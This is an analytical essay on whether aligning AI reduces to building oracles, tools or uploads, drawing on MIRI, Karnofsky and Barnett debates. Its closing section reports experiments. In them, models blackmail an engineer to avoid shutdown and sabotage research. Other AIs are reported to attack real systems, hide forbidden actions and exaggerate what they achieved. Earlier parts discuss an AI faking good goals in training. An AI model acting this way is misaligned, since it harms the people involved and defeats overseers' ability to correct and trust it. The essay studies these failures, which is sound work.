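Yudkowsky argues that an oracle would need goals, though people who propose one often say it wouldn't. Very few of a computer's possible outputs are good answers to a hard question, so something has to steer the machine towards them. The machine has to choose which information to gather and which lines of thought to follow, and he assumed it would also have to improve its own code. We overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who is asked the time says "7:30" without feeling that they wanted anything, but they had to turn their head and look at a watch they had bought.

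Yudkowsky grants that we can quibble over whether to call this steering a goal, but he worries that a very powerful search can find answers with terrible side effects if it doesn't account for what people value. He argues that a safe oracle would have to consider the consequences of its own answers and warn us if we were about to lose something we care about. An oracle that could do that would also know which questions we should ask. He therefore asks why anyone would keep the human questioners rather than "just unleash the should function".

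Suppose we can ask an oracle "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" and get a correct answer. Running that code would give us a Friendly AI. This counts as a real reduction because the only extra work is typing the question and running the program, which someone could do without knowing how the oracle was built.

Alex_Altair's summary uses a different question, "What should I do?" Correct answers to it would be nearly as useful. A person who asked it before every decision and always followed the advice would do what a Friendly AI would have them do, though only as fast as a human can read and act.

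Yudkowsky has a separate argument about side effects. Suppose we tell the oracle to affect the world only through its answers. No machine can obey this instruction, because even a spinning hard drive has a tiny gravitational pull on everything around it, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. If we then say that small effects don't count, we need a rule about which effects do. Yudkowsky calls this "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem", but adds that he isn't saying nobody could build an oracle. His argument shows that building a safe oracle and building a Friendly AI share some work. It isn't a reduction, because a rule that picks out large and harmful side effects might be much simpler than a full account of what is good, and wouldn't give us that account.

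### Extending the claim to other designs

In *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, tried to cover the remaining possibilities. He considered four kinds of oracle, and argued that the oracles people propose are either FAI-complete or unsafe.

An oracle, a machine whose goal is to answer questions, needs many exceptions to that goal. It mustn't seize other people's computers to work out an answer, trick its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make it more predictable. Muehlhauser thinks the list is virtually endless, and concludes that a safe goal must contain a full specification of human values. That doesn't follow, since a few general restrictions might cover most of the list. One reader offered a deliberately silly counterexample, a machine designed to behave well inside its box and go wild outside it. This machine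 is a safe oracle as long as the box holds, even though it is nothing like a Friendly AI.

An advisor works out what we ought to do, so it is FAI-complete almost by definition. Muehlhauser argues that it needs either a complete formal statement of human values or a formal method for finding them, and also a full theory of how to act on those values.

Muehlhauser argues that if a question-answering machine can tell us what we ought to do, it is an advisor. If it can't, many of the plans it recommends will be unsafe, because what counts as safe depends on what people value. Only the first half of this argument is a reduction; the second is a warning. One reader gave the example of a cure for cancer that works by killing every living cell. Another replied that it would never pass the safety tests for new drugs, which already protect us from human mistakes. That is a good reply for anything we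 can test on a small scale first, but it doesn't help with a technology whose first trial affects everyone.

**Predictors.** A predictor only gives probabilities of future events, but publishing a forecast can change what happens. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail with probability p, and let f(p) be the real probability once the depositors have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate only if

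p = f(p)

More than one forecast of a bank's failure may prove accurate once depositors hear it. If the forecast is 5%, depositors stay calm and the actual risk is 5%. If it is 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the actual risk is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a machine that selects forecasts only for accuracy has no basis for choosing the one that saves the bank. Muehlhauser concludes that a powerful predictor has an implicit goal of making the world match its predictions.

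Some readers doubted this, since a program that updates probabilities needn't search for the forecast that will come true. Another suggested making the predictor output nothing on some randomly chosen occasions, and having it always forecast what would happen if this were one of them. Each forecast would then describe a world in which nobody sees it, so the predictor wouldn't take the forecast's own influence into account. But once governments depend on the machine, it may only be able to forecast how badly things would go without it. In any case, Muehlhauser argues here that predictors are dangerous, and gives no way of turning a safe one into a Friendly AI.

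Alex_Altair's entry also discusses two other designs. A *tool AI* is "just a calculator" and makes no decisions of its own. Alex_Altair argues that it still has to decide how many resources to use and how to present its answers clearly, and that it must be FAI-complete because it could go catastrophically wrong in so many ways. A *Nanny AI*, proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, would be moderately more intelligent than humans and would stop anyone from building something more advanced until people understood the risks better. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon argued that this too is FAI-complete.

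An early version of the entry stated that someone had "noticed" that a Nanny AI is FAI-complete, and that building one "would" require solving the problems of Friendly AI. A later version changed "noticed" to "argued" and "would" to "could", which is more accurate. A Nanny AI that monitors data centres and shuts down dangerous projects doesn't give its owner a Friendly AI, so the claim is method-bound: it concerns only how people might have to build a Nanny AI. The broad claim about *every* safe design therefore rests on a handful of cases, most of which aren't reductions, whereas Cook and Levin's theorem covers every problem in NP with a single proof.

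### Karnofsky's defence of tools

The best-known reply came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had been looking into whether to recommend donations to the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he complained that the Institute had ignored the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it.

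Karnofsky describes both kinds of program in two steps:

1. Calculate which action would do best by some measure, given a fixed set of data.
2. For a tool, explain the result clearly to the user. For an agent, carry out the action.

If programmers can separate the steps, they can always choose the tool version of step 2. A tool's instructions don't reward it for getting the user to react in a certain way, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone. If it needs more data, it can report that, and people can decide whether to collect it.

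He also thought that tools were safer than supposedly Friendly agents. He imagined that the Institute had built an agent, and that 100 of the world's most qualified people had found no flaw in the Institute's argument that it was Friendly. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched the agent on, because complex, untested plans usually fail.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) focuses on how the machine would explain its recommendations. If we ask a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a superintelligence recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. So we would want the machine to choose explanations that people can understand, which means it would choose what to tell us based on how the explanation affects us.

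He borrows a commenter's example of how this goes wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports, accurately, that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. The machine chose a true statement because of its effect. If we reward it for good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, it may also tell us something false to get us to do what it rates as good.

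This is a strong objection to the idea that a tool is safe just because it doesn't act, but it applies only if the machine optimises the explanation. Google Maps draws every route by the same fixed rule, whatever the driver will do next. We could require a superintelligence to display its results by a fixed rule too, but we might then understand very little of what it displayed.

Yudkowsky argued in the reply that building a tool AI and building a Friendly AI overlap a great deal, and that he would want "mostly—though not quite exactly—the same kind of team" for both. He granted that a tool that didn't rewrite its own code would remove one part of the work. He didn't argue that tool AI is FAI-complete, which is a stronger claim. Two projects can need the same experts and still differ in difficulty, as a footbridge and a suspension bridge both need structural engineers.

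### The same reduction as good news

Karnofsky made another point that bears directly on FAI-completeness. He thought a tool AI might help so much with designing Friendly AI as to "render any previous work on 'Friendliness theory' moot". This is Yudkowsky's reduction with the opposite moral. Both men believed that a good enough question-answering machine would lead quickly to a Friendly AI. In terms of effort:

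effort(oracle) ≥ effort(Friendly AI) − t

Yudkowsky takes this to show that an oracle must be very hard to build, since Friendly AI is very hard and t is tiny. But effort(Friendly AI) means the least work by any route, and one route is to build an oracle and ask it how to build a Friendly AI. If a trustworthy oracle took 50 researcher-years, a Friendly AI would take barely more than 50.

Everyone who found Friendly AI hard had been trying to work it out directly, without an oracle, so their experience is evidence only about that route. To reach the pessimistic conclusion, Yudkowsky also needs to show that nobody can build the oracle easily, which is what he set out to prove. Without that, the reduction implies only that the two problems are either both hard or both easy.

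### Shane Legg's passive predictor

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a more cautious proposal in the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*. He imagined a machine that takes in data and maintains one enormous probability distribution, halting after each update. People could look up what they wanted in it, such as the chance of one event given another. Legg compared it to GZIP, a common file-compression program, because a good predictor is also a good compressor. He thought the danger would come from what people did with the machine. Karnofsky noticed how close Legg's proposal was to his own in the part of his essay reposted on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

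Yudkowsky doubted that a question-answering machine could be both passive and powerful. To predict the world, it would have to build and run models of whatever the world contains. If someone asked what a typical unfriendly AI would do, the machine might have to run one. If it searched through all possible programs for the best compressor, the program it found might contain a self-improving AI.

Legg agreed that searching through arbitrary programs could be a problem, but said he had in mind something simpler, such as context tree weighting, which predicts the next symbol from the few before it. Yudkowsky asked whether that could infer Newton's laws, and said that if it couldn't, it fell well short of an oracle. Legg accepted that it might fall short, but said it could still be valuable. He gave the example of the investor Jim Simons, who had made $3 billion the previous year from a company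 that used computers to find patterns in financial markets.

Large language models have since settled part of this argument. They start out as passive predictors of text and learn enough to state Newton's laws and solve problems with them. So a machine can meet Yudkowsky's standard without anyone giving it a goal in the world. But developers trained these models by searching an immense space of possible networks, not by using context tree weighting. That is closer to what worried Yudkowsky, and nobody fully understands the resulting networks.

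### An oracle that may refuse or make mistakes

The reduction needs a correct answer to one very hard question, so an oracle that declines to answer it gives us no Friendly AI. Yudkowsky also considered refusal, and told another commenter that the best possible oracle "can refuse to answer". He meant a machine that checks the distant effects of its answers and withholds the harmful ones. That takes good judgement about what is harmful, so his oracle would still contain most of what Friendly AI needs.

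A machine can also use a crude rule to refuse questions. Arbital's *Oracle* mentions one that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. Nobody could ask it what to do, because that question isn't a theorem. *Oracle* grants that we might be able to build this machine safely, but objects that "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world". Even if the objection is right, the example means that a design can be safe without being FAI-complete. Someone defending the claim that every safe superintelligence is FAI-complete then has to narrow it to those *useful enough to save the world*. The narrower claim needs a separate argument about what saving the world requires.

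Mistakes matter just as much. Suppose an oracle answers "What should I do?" correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that it gets 1,000 decisions in a row right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Such a machine would be a very poor Friendly AI, but an excellent adviser to someone who could spot and undo its mistakes.

We can catch a machine's errors on some questions. For example, a machine whose proofs of theorems are wrong half the time is still useful, because a proof-checking program can reject the bad ones. But the reduction depends on asking for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, and that answer is among the hardest to check. We have no program that can check it, because to write one we would have to say exactly what the right thing is.

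*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines various ways of controlling an oracle, finds problems with them, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2008 comments that he returned to the oracle idea every year or so, because Nick Bostrom thought it might be important, and asked how much safety it would provide. That is a better question than whether an oracle is FAI-complete, because a machine could be much safer than a free agent and much easier to build than a Friendly AI, and still not be safe enough.

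### What language-model assistants have tested

Yudkowsky wrote of any oracle "into which you can type" his question. Today that describes every chat assistant. If we ask one for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, it can only reply that nobody knows how to write it. People also ask assistants what they should do about jobs, illnesses and quarrels, and often get useful advice. Nobody had to build a Friendly AI first. Useful answers to ordinary questions therefore don't require one. (Whether *right* answers would require a solved theory of ethics is a separate question.)

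This doesn't refute the original argument, which was about a superintelligence whose plans no human could check. Someone who gets advice about changing jobs, by contrast, can compare it with their own judgement and ask a friend. If the advice turns out badly, the damage is limited.

In mathematics, AI has already gone beyond what people could do. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 AI-produced results on October 6, 2026. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to approximate the answer even slightly better than a standard method does. The proof came with a certificate for Lean, a proof-checking program, so people could trust it before they understood it.

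The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, Aaronson, had known her, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked an AI model, Astra, for the main claims about one component, it pieced them together from all over the paper. This is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised against Karnofsky, that a tool can give a correct answer without being able to make it clear. The difficulty did no harm here because Lean had checked the proof.

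Existing oracles are strong only on questions whose answers are easy to check. The FAI-completeness claim is about oracles that are strong on questions whose answers are hard to check, such as how a government should reorganise its economy. There is still little evidence about such oracles.

Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, and for a few years the leading language models were mostly tools. Companies now run the same models as agents that write and execute code. He was right that programmers can separate the two versions of step 2, but many customers wanted the version that acts.

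### Would an aligned AI upload me?

Another argument links alignment to uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running a working copy, or emulation, on a computer. The essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* makes two claims about this link, in opposite directions.

The first claim is that uploading is *sufficient* for alignment. A faster copy of someone would usually care about the original at least a little, and would sometimes share the original's aims almost perfectly. If so, anyone who can upload people can also make aligned superhuman minds, which means alignment is no harder than uploading.

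The second claim, which would make alignment at least as hard as uploading, is that uploading is *necessary* for alignment. The weaker form is that building a smarter agent aligned with a typical person is very difficult in practice unless the agent contains an emulation of that person. The stronger form is that perfect alignment is impossible without an emulation.

The evidence that alignment requires uploading is much weaker. The essay's author has never seen a convincing plan for alignment without uploading, and notes that many smart people have failed to find one. This claim covers only the methods people have considered so far. In reply to a comment, the author also argues that a person's values may be about as complex as their whole mind, so an AI would have to run the mind to work out what the values imply.

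If that were true, every aligned AI would have an upload inside it and the reduction would hold. But how much detail an AI needs depends on the standard of success. The essay concedes that an AI serving someone needn't know how she bends her wrist when flossing. Close friends look after each other's interests with only a rough idea of what the other wants, and no one could extract an upload of one friend from the other's brain. The essay also acknowledges a counterexample, a boxed superintelligence that proves theorems for a user without emulating anyone, though the author doubts it would matter much in practice.

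The author has also given a shorter argument that alignment must be at least as hard as uploading. A person who wants to be uploaded would want an aligned machine to do it, so solving alignment would lead to uploading.

### Why this proves too much

The shorter argument applies equally to anything else a person might want. For example, an aligned superintelligence would cure cancer if asked, so alignment is at least as hard as curing cancer. Before October 2026, one could also have argued that alignment was at least as hard as proving the Unique Games Conjecture, because an aligned superintelligence would prove it if asked.

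AI then proved the conjecture while alignment methods were still imperfect. Three weeks earlier, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) had recalled that twenty years ago most computer scientists thought an AI takeover in their lifetimes was fantasy. Many said that warning signs would come first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving major mathematical problems, and that this would be the time to panic. He wrote that these "wild prophecies have come true". Evidently a machine can prove the conjecture without its makers having solved alignment.

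This doesn't show that alignment is easier than the conjecture was. It shows that the conjecture told us nothing about alignment. An aligned superintelligence takes two kinds of work. Let C be the effort of making the machine capable and L the extra effort of aligning it. If an aligned superintelligence would do X for us at a small further cost t, then

C + L ≥ effort(X) − t

Suppose X takes 100 researcher-years, t is 2 and C is 500. Then L ≥ 98 − 500 = −402, which is true however easy alignment is, because C alone exceeds 98. AI companies are doing the work in C anyway, and people who ask how hard alignment is want to know about L.

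To learn anything about L, we need an X that people couldn't get from an equally capable machine they didn't trust. A mathematical proof fails this test, because Lean can check a proof from any source. Uploading partly passes it. Most of the difficulty is in the scanning and neuroscience, which depend on capability, but confirming that a copy was faithful would also be hard, and few people would want an untrusted machine to operate on their brain. The argument shows at most that alignment includes getting honest and careful work on something hard to check.

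Yudkowsky's oracle does better on this test. We couldn't check the code of a Friendly AI, so we couldn't just take it from a machine we didn't trust. But the machine's capability could still replace much of the human work of writing the code. Suppose unaided people would need 1,000 researcher-years to write it, and a superintelligence could work it out in an afternoon. L then has to cover only the work of making sure the machine reports what it has found honestly and completely. That could take 30 researcher-years or 3,000, and we can't tell which from the 1,000 figure.

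## Understanding language and human values

An oracle is of little use to someone who can't tell it what they want. Long before language models existed, this looked like an obstacle to aligning any AI. Telling a machine what we want seems to require that it understand language and human values about as well as a person does. If so, alignment is at least as hard as building such a machine. Anyone who also thought that understanding language was AI-complete had to conclude that alignment was at least as hard as building human-level AI.

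The source problem here is understanding language and human values. Commercial AI models now do this well enough to give sensible answers to most moral questions people ask them. This should show what happens to an argument about alignment when its source problem turns out to be easier than expected, but it has led to a long dispute because the people best known for the argument say they never made it.

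### A wish that goes wrong

In 2007 Yudkowsky told a story about the Outcome Pump, a time machine with no intelligence that keeps resetting the world until a condition set by its user comes true. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and the user hurriedly asks for her to end up far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which meets the condition.

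The user could have added that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible burns. Ruling out burns would still leave other injuries, and so on. A firefighter doesn't need such a list, because firefighters already care about most of what would be on it. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe wish would have to contain all the judgements the user would make about possible outcomes. He argued that this information is finite, because a brain is finite, but not small.

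In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the story as proof that he expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. He pointed out that it "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He is right that the story is about how much information a wish has to contain. But he also used that point about information as a step in a longer argument about AI, and the dispute is about that argument.

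### The complexity of value

Yudkowsky's general thesis in *Complexity of value* is that an AI that had to do the right thing without learning anything more from people would need goals that no short program could express. A machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible would be far simpler to specify.

His main evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The list can't be reduced to happiness just because things on it, such as freedom, often make people happier. A powerful machine whose only goal was happiness would have no reason to provide freedom if it could produce more happiness by filling the universe with brains fixed at maximum pleasure.

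The thesis has three parts:

- **Intrinsic complexity.** What we value consists of many separate facts that no simple rule generates.
- **Incompressibility.** Attempts to find a short formula for all of them will fail.
- **Fragility.** A description that is nearly right can be worth nothing. If an exact description took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve 0% of the possible value instead of 95%. For example, it might fill the world with everything that makes a life go well, except anyone conscious to live it.

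Yudkowsky supports the second part by pointing out that most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description. There are about 2^80 times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as of 990, so only about one in 10^24 can be shortened by ten bytes. (His own figure, fewer than one in 1,024, is for saving ten bits.) This argument is weak because it concerns strings picked at random, whereas evolution and culture produced human values, possibly by a process with a short description. Yudkowsky allows for that, but replies that a program that re-ran evolution until something like humanity appeared would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of intelligent species on the way.

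Even if all three parts are true, complexity of value is a method-bound argument that alignment is hard, because it counts only against writing an AI's values by hand. Yudkowsky compares this to writing a rule that recognises cats in pictures, which he considers impossible. But by 2016, when he last edited the page, neural networks could recognise cats very well because they had learned from labelled pictures. He also concluded that an AI would have to *learn* complex values.

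Yudkowsky also expected machines to generalize less well from what they learn about values than from what they learn about facts. Reasoning about facts has a simple core, preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, so a machine that learns to answer some factual questions is likely to do well on very different ones. He thought values had no such core, so a machine trained to act well on some problems might act badly on others, a prediction that experiments can test.

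### Telling an AI to do the right thing

If an AI understands English, we might skip the list and just tell it to do the right thing. Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* collects reasons to doubt that this would work.

The clearest reason is that the examples an AI learns from have gaps. Suppose 18 things matter to whether an outcome is good, but only 17 of them differ between the good and bad examples. The eighteenth might be the presence of conscious people, which every example includes because nobody thought to describe a world without them. The AI then can't tell whether consciousness matters, since a rule with all 18 conditions and a rule with only 17 fit the examples equally well. This causes little trouble in ordinary situations, but an AI that searches for the best outcome by its own rule will consider very unusual outcomes, and may choose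 one with no conscious people.

The page also says that people work out what is right partly by doing philosophy, which raises questions that never come up when they tell blue from green. We can't avoid this by defining "right" as whatever a person would agree to, because a powerful AI might find arguments that persuade people of anything.

A critic replying beneath the page makes three points. First, the argument assumes a particular account of how an AI would come to understand language, and the critic thinks 90% confidence in that account is hard to justify. Second, if values contain a lot of information, an AI may need proportionally more data to learn them, but that doesn't make the problem different in kind. Third, an AI could "do the right thing" without scoring every outcome and finding the maximum. Most people have an incomplete set of tentative views about what is right, along with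 some firm ones, such as not overriding other people's choices, and an AI could act on similar views.

The reply's second point has held up very well. Developers got models to use the word "right" sensibly by training them on far more text, without a theory of what the word means. Today's assistants also mostly behave as its third point described, asking a question or declining a request without ranking all possible futures. But the page was about machines that search for extreme outcomes. Today's assistants don't do this, so their behavior is little evidence of how such machines would act.

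### Modelling values, stating them and acting on them

People who argue about whether AI "understands" human values often mean different things by it. An AI could do any of the following:

1. Model human values, which means predicting what people would judge good or bad.
2. State them in a form people can use. Researchers call this value identification, and it would give us a function or procedure that takes a description of an outcome and returns a reliable judgement of how good it is.
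3. Act on them.

A good con artist has to do the first very well to make a living. He could probably do the second too if we asked, though he might lie or keep quiet, as an AI might. He doesn't do the third.

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had largely supplied the second. If someone described an outcome and asked whether it was good, GPT-4 would usually give a reasonable answer, with "fidelity approaching an average human". Barnett expected later models to do even better. He argued that people now had something close to a usable value function, though he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it judged. He also said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected such a function to be hard to get, and that they should therefore lower their estimate of how hard alignment is.

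If human values take a great deal of information to describe, an AI is unlikely to end up with them by luck. Barnett's answer is that once a model can judge outcomes, a very short instruction to ask the model what's good is enough to refer to the whole description. We then don't have to write the values out, even though they are as complex as before.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect such a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If a person judges the AI's work by pressing a button, for example, an AI that wants the button pressed might drug the person or build a robot to press it. He granted that a perfect judge could simplify some approaches to alignment, but thought they would still fail because nobody knows how to give an AI any particular goal. Barnett was more hopeful that people could stay in control of the judging, partly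 because checking work is usually easier than producing it.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued that answering moral questions as well as a person isn't enough. He thought the hard part of specifying values was finding something "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning something that stays good when a powerful machine pursues it as far as it can. Suppose a model mistakenly gives the top score to one bad plan in a million. A person who tests it on ten plans will almost certainly miss the mistake, but a machine that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand of these bad plans and could easily choose one, because they all have the top score.

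This is a good objection to using a language model as the target of an unlimited search. Barnett's reply, that the standard had risen, was fair. Yudkowsky's story was about capturing the judgements that *you* would make, which are ordinary human judgements. What people would value after ideal reflection is a further question for ethics. Yudkowsky had also recommended that the first powerful AIs do limited tasks, such as curing cancer without terrible side effects, and ordinary judgement is much more useful for such tasks than for running the universe.

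Another participant in the dispute pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Unlike a stranger on the phone, a language model can read all the details of a decision and easily give millions of judgements. Whether these abilities help with alignment depends on finding a method that uses them.

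### What MIRI researchers had written

Replying to Barnett about the history, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He said the hard part had always been making it care. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone of denying this. He was talking about *stating* values, which falls between understanding them and caring about them. The original texts contain good evidence for both positions.

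Barnett's best evidence is that MIRI often listed specifying values as a major problem in its own right. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* has a separate section on value specification. Taylor, Yudkowsky and two co-authors (2016) named two major obstacles to alignment: "specifying the right kind of objective functions" and avoiding harm even when the objective doesn't quite match what the designers intended. Neither is the problem of getting an AI to care about an objective that is already correctly specified. In the same year, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey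 cared about.

But the MIRI researchers had also said for years that understanding isn't enough. Soares warned in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". In its 2017 agenda, MIRI compared such a machine to people, who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

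The best-known passage on this side comes from a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI. He was answering the claim that an AI too stupid to understand "be Friendly" would be too stupid to be dangerous, while an AI that did understand would obey. Bensinger summed up his reply as "the genie knows, but doesn't care", meaning that a superintelligence might understand the instruction perfectly but have no motivation to follow it.

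In that essay, the genie cares about the goal its programmers wrote into an early and much less capable version, which Bensinger called the seed. The programmers have to write the goal before the AI is clever enough to help them. By the time it understands what they meant, it already has the goal they wrote. Barnett is right that this is partly an argument about stating values, since the trouble starts with a badly written goal, but it is also an argument about caring, as Bensinger says. These were a single problem for the kind of AI he imagined, because programmers gave it a goal by writing that goal into the program.

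Modern training separates the problem of stating human values from the problem of making a system pursue them. We can get a good statement of human values by asking a language model, but the model has no line of code where we could write that statement in as its goal. Much of the disagreement probably arose because the texts didn't distinguish these two problems, and each side read them as if they were about only one.

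The expected timing was also wrong. A commenter wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that this was well said. If AI comes to understand language just before it gains overwhelming power, nobody has time to use that understanding for safety. In fact, AI understood language years earlier. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had predicted this, and called it an update to some of their models of AI. Bensinger also said that MIRI should have been more explicit about the problem of getting an AI to adopt a goal. The record therefore supports Barnett's claim that MIRI treated value specification as a serious problem, but not the cruder claim, which Barnett never made, that MIRI expected a superintelligence not to understand us.

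### Diamonds instead of human values

If the hard part is making an AI care, it might be just as hard with a very simple goal. Soares wrote that most of the alignment problem lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and estimated that choosing what to point it at makes up less than 20% of the problem. The standard example is a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define as carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, but nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that reliably pursues making it. One commenter guessed that learning how to build one accounts for "half to most" of the alignment problem.

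This suggests a new reduction with a different source problem. Alignment would be at least as hard as making an AI pursue any chosen goal in the real world, and language models haven't solved that. But it isn't clear that every solution of alignment would give us a diamond maximiser:

- Suppose we find a general method for giving an AI whatever goal we choose. Then we can put in diamonds where we would have put human values, and the reduction holds with almost no translation cost.
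- Suppose we have one AI that tries to do what its operator wants. If we ask for diamonds it will make some, and it will stop when we tell it to. That isn't a machine that cares only about diamonds. We could ask it to design one, but this is the argument that proves too much, since we could also ask it to cure cancer.
- Suppose we find a method that works only for human values, perhaps because models learn from text written by people who hold them. This would give us no help with diamonds, since nobody has a library written by creatures who care only about diamonds.

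The reduction therefore holds for the first kind of solution but not for the others. Getting an AI to pursue diamonds might even be harder than getting it to pursue decent human behaviour.

The diamond example does show that the pessimistic case need not assume that human values are complex. If nobody can steer the goals that training produces, and the goal we want takes N bits to describe, the chance of getting it by luck is roughly 1 in 2^N. Even for a very simple goal, with N = 100, the chance is about 1 in 10^30, so the extra complexity of human values hardly matters. The argument then depends entirely on the premise that nobody can steer the goals.

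Bensinger believes this because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad preferences. If an AI is wrong about chemistry, its predictions will fail and training will correct it, but an AI that cares about the wrong thing can still be an excellent chemist. One critic replied that developers choose what training punishes, so if half of the training examples reward good conduct, training will punish bad conduct as much as bad chemistry.

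Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes it can best do so by acting as if it wanted diamonds. It would behave perfectly in training, so training would have nothing to correct. The critic thought this ignored how detailed the feedback becomes as an AI improves. Good behaviour in training can't resolve their disagreement, because both expect it. Better evidence comes from testing whether the good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training.

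### Experiments on knowing and acting

Anthropic found in 2025 that AI models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working on its own reads company emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. One of them clearly identified the moral problem, writing in its reasoning that this "could be considered blackmail" and calling it an ethical grey area, but it went ahead because being shut down would end its work.

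Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would fix this. Their main experiments further trained Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are given in tokens, which are short pieces of words.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
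|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of those explained examples | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to *users* facing dilemmas | About 1% |
| The advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

(The constitution is Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act and why.)

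Training on thousands of examples of the right action made surprisingly little difference, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Explaining the reasons helped much more. In the advice set, the AI never faces a temptation itself but tells a person what to do. Training on this set still improved the model's own behavior in the tests, and the model did better on a broader audit than models trained on imitations of the test.

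Training a model to state good values well changed what it did, which counts against distinguishing too sharply between stating values and acting on them. It also counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's prediction that good conduct on some moral problems won't carry over to very different ones. In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of which targeted blackmail. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through later training on harmless behaviour.

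A blackmail rate of 19 per cent is still far too high. After the training on documents, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, because they had learned Claude's values partly as facts about somebody else. In one test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Anthropic's shorter summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that in one test Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on imitations of the test, so their scores are weaker evidence. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. They acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic.

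Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested fixes for ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a separate benchmark and in long conversations designed to expose bad behaviour. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained partway through its development on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Any effect was mostly confined to tests resembling the documents, and tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. On realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, but Anthropic's later training was aimed at harmless behaviour, which may have helped preserve the effect.

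In December 2026, Lindsey, of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had shown in *Teaching Claude Why* that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Lindsey's assessment is compatible with that finding, but it means that their best results weren't typical. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do.

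The gap also appears in failures much more ordinary than blackmail. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that exaggerate what they have achieved, sometimes well enough to fool an AI reviewer instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. Yet an AI asked to review work critically gives a reasonable account in straightforward cases. A model can therefore recognise an exaggerated report and still write one, which a lack of understanding doesn't explain well.

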